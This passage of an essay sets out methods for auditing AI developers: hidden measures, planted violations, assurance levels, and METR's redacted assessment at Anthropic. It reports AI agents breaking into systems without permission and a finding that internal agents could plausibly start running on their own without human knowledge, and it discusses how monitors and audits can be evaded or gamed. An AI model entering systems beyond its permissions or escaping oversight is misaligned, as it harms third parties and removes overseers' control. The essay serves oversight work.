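The developer should know the definition of a violation and the penalties for one, but not every search term, test scenario and monitor that the auditor uses. A developer that knows the search terms could train its models, even by accident, to avoid those words. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, and to set their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. Auditors have to replace hidden measures regularly, because a published scenario may end up in the training data of later models.

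### 6. Plant known violations

To find out how many violations reviewers miss, the auditor can add transcripts with known violations to the pile without telling the reviewers which they are. Suppose that the auditor plants 100 and the reviewers catch 80. In the 10,000 real runs, they find four violations. The best simple estimate of the true number is

violations found / share of planted cases caught = 4 / 0.80 = 5

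This is a rate of 0.05%, or about 4,200 violations in the 8.35 million logged runs. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four discoveries. The usual 95% range for a count of four is about 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing by 0.80 gives 1.4 to 12.8 violations per 10,000 runs, or between 1,100 and 10,700 in all the logged runs. Adding real runs would narrow this range far more than adding planted cases.

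Incomplete logs could matter even more. If 1% of the 1.65 million runs without complete logs contained a violation, that would add another 16,500.

The planted cases have to be about as hard to notice as real ones. Suppose that 50 of the 100 are obvious and reviewers catch 48 of them, while the other 50 are subtle and reviewers catch 32. If all four real cases they found are subtle, the estimate rises to 4/0.64, or a little over six. Transcripts of past incidents, with the names and dates changed, are good material because the incidents really happened.

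Altered transcripts are enough to test human reviewers, but to test a live monitor, someone has to attempt a break-in while the monitor is running, on a machine the auditor owns. The METR and Redwood exercise at OpenAI had a similar purpose, which was to find conduct that the monitors would miss.

### 7. Recheck the link on a schedule

A detection rate of 80% may not last. If reviewers catch only 40% of violations by the developer's next model, four discoveries would mean ten violations instead of five. An auditor who still used the old rate would report no change even though the true number had doubled. The contact survey drifted in a similar way during the epidemic, as people began to report fewer contacts for a given number of visits.

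Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. In the example, the rate might apply only to the current model with its current monitors and tools.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates findings about a model's behaviour as the quickest to go out of date. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. The paper puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would be about three releases behind by the time of the next audit. A sensible schedule might repeat the planted cases every month and whenever a new model comes out, and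 review the company's decision-making once a year. A serious incident should trigger an immediate recheck.

### 8. Report steps, behaviour and harm separately

A single grade would let good procedure make up for bad conduct. The example could instead lead to three findings:

- **Steps taken:** the developer kept complete logs of 83.5% of runs, and staff reviewed 97% of alerts within a day.
- **Behaviour observed:** agents entered systems without permission in about five of every 10,000 logged runs, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.8. There is no estimate for the other runs.
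- **Harm:** two outside organisations reported intrusions and one of them lost data. Nobody knows how many others failed to notice.

Whether the developer complied depends on exactly what it promised. If it promised that its agents would never enter a system without permission, the four confirmed cases show that it broke the promise. If it promised fewer than one violation per 10,000 runs, it almost certainly broke that too, because even the low end of the range is above one. If it promised fewer than ten, the estimate of five suggests compliance, but the range extends to 12.8, so the evidence is inconclusive.

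### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on the logs deserves much more trust than one based on the developer's summaries, even if both follow the same eight steps. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. Auditors should have more access at higher levels and when the audit's scope is wider. This access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

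| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, covering risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, covering all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
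| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To check the promise about break-ins, an auditor at AAL-1 might test a model and read the developer's own list of incidents. At AAL-2, the auditor could draw the sample and compare the logs with chip use. But a developer determined to deceive the auditor could still run agents on hidden chips. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out, so no audit available today can establish that a dishonest developer kept its promise.

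An audit after a violation requires different access. METR's recommendations include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should also be able to search the training data for similar incidents, since a model may have learned the behaviour there.

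Brundage and colleagues warn that without high standards, auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because testing one component can mislead them about the overall risk. For example, a monitor that works perfectly on customers' runs provides little evidence about 3 million training runs it never reads.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

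In the autumn of 2026, METR carried out one of the deepest outside examinations of an AI developer. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Although this was not an audit of break-ins, it is a good test of how much an outside group can learn and how much of that it can publish.

The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic progress and headcount, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

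METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The public evidence is mostly a capability index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

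The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a staff survey in which employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People can produce much more code without improving models at the same rate, and they may overestimate their own gains. If METR's estimate is right, an auditor who used the survey as a direct measure of progress would have been wrong by a factor of about six.

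Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

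Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could worsen the risks by showing other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument for keeping the evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

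### What outsiders could conclude

Outsiders can conclude that a capable group with unusual access believes Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. They can examine the index, which is the weaker part of the evidence, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest. METR's researchers also disagreed, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same data might have reached a different figure.

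The access was still valuable because it exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August, in the public version of a risk report, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

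METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. Readers know this because METR disclosed it. An audit contract should set the questions in advance and require the auditor to list any that the company withdraws. Otherwise, a company could remove whichever question was going badly.

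An audit of break-ins might need fewer redactions, because details of an agent's misconduct are less useful to competitors than details of how to train a better model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives some support for this. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that the report identifies. The report's main finding was uncomfortable. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge.

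A company can also limit an investigation without redacting anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes a similar statement about redactions in its account of the Hugging Face hack. But the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to limit their work to events between 7 and 13 July. Readers got an almost complete account of that week but had to rely on OpenAI for the rest.

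### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Audits like this cost little by the standards of frontier developers. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each run, 10,000 runs take 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year. METR's study took about half a person-year. Long runs take much more time, however. A small developer also needs as many runs as a large one to reach the same precision, so a regulator could reasonably accept less precise estimates from small developers.

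AI reviewers would cut the cost, provided the auditor tests them with planted cases too. They may also have a conflict of interest. The Next Web describes how Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to check one of the company's reports for omissions. Claude took 24 minutes, pointed out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. This is encouraging, but an independent auditor should also use a model from another developer.

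Privacy is harder to protect, because customers' sessions can contain medical records or unreleased software. The auditor can remove names, read the transcripts on the developer's premises and take no copies. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. A summary can omit a violation, so the auditor would have to plant violations in the original material and check whether the summaries include them. Some intrusion will remain, and customers should know about it before they use the agent.

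Trade secrets can leak through an auditor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to details of unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codenames. Precautions like these reduce the risk but don't remove it. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information.

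A company can also divide access among several people. Gomez and colleagues discuss tiers of access and secure rooms, and prefer a permanent internal head of audit who works with outside specialists. The internal staff can see the most sensitive material, while the outsiders make the result more credible. Brundage and colleagues would allow the public report to be redacted, while the board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version. Thezvi goes further and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report.

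### Who pays, and who is qualified

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR avoids this by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its assessments, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. But it still depends on the companies for free use of their models, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

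Staff can also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brundage and colleagues want stronger protections, including disclosure of all financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Developers could also pay into a common fund from which a regulator hires and assigns the auditors. They could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, though they could still shut out a strict one unless auditors had a legal right of access.

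There are also too few people who can do this work, and the White House accord requires six companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but training good auditors takes longer than raising money. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and creating a public-interest body to oversee them. That body could test auditors with planted cases. A firm that misses 60 of 100 known break-ins should not certify anyone, whatever its staff's qualifications.

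### Hidden measures and the checklist as a proxy

This audit can use hidden measures without punishing developers under a secret rule, because the rule is public and only the means of detection is secret, as with an unmarked police car on a road with a posted speed limit. A bad reading on a hidden proxy should lead the auditor to look more closely, and the auditor should penalise the developer only for a confirmed violation of the published definition. The developer should also be able to see the evidence and correct factual errors before publication.

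The eight steps could themselves become a proxy, which is harder to prevent. A developer could complete all of them with a narrow definition of "enter", planted cases that anyone would notice and a safety case that nobody tries to defeat. If buyers and regulators only check whether the audit had eight steps, developers have an incentive to hire the most lenient auditor.

One protection is to compare an audit's findings with break-ins that come to light later. Suppose that over the next two years, victims and journalists uncover 20 break-ins from the audited period, all in runs that the auditor had examined. If the auditor had found 16 of them, the claim that reviewers catch 80% looks sound. If it had found only three, the planted cases were too easy or the reviewers have got worse. This check is slow, and it can't include break-ins that nobody discovers. For a faster check, a second auditor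 could re-examine a random part of the sample without seeing the first auditor's findings.
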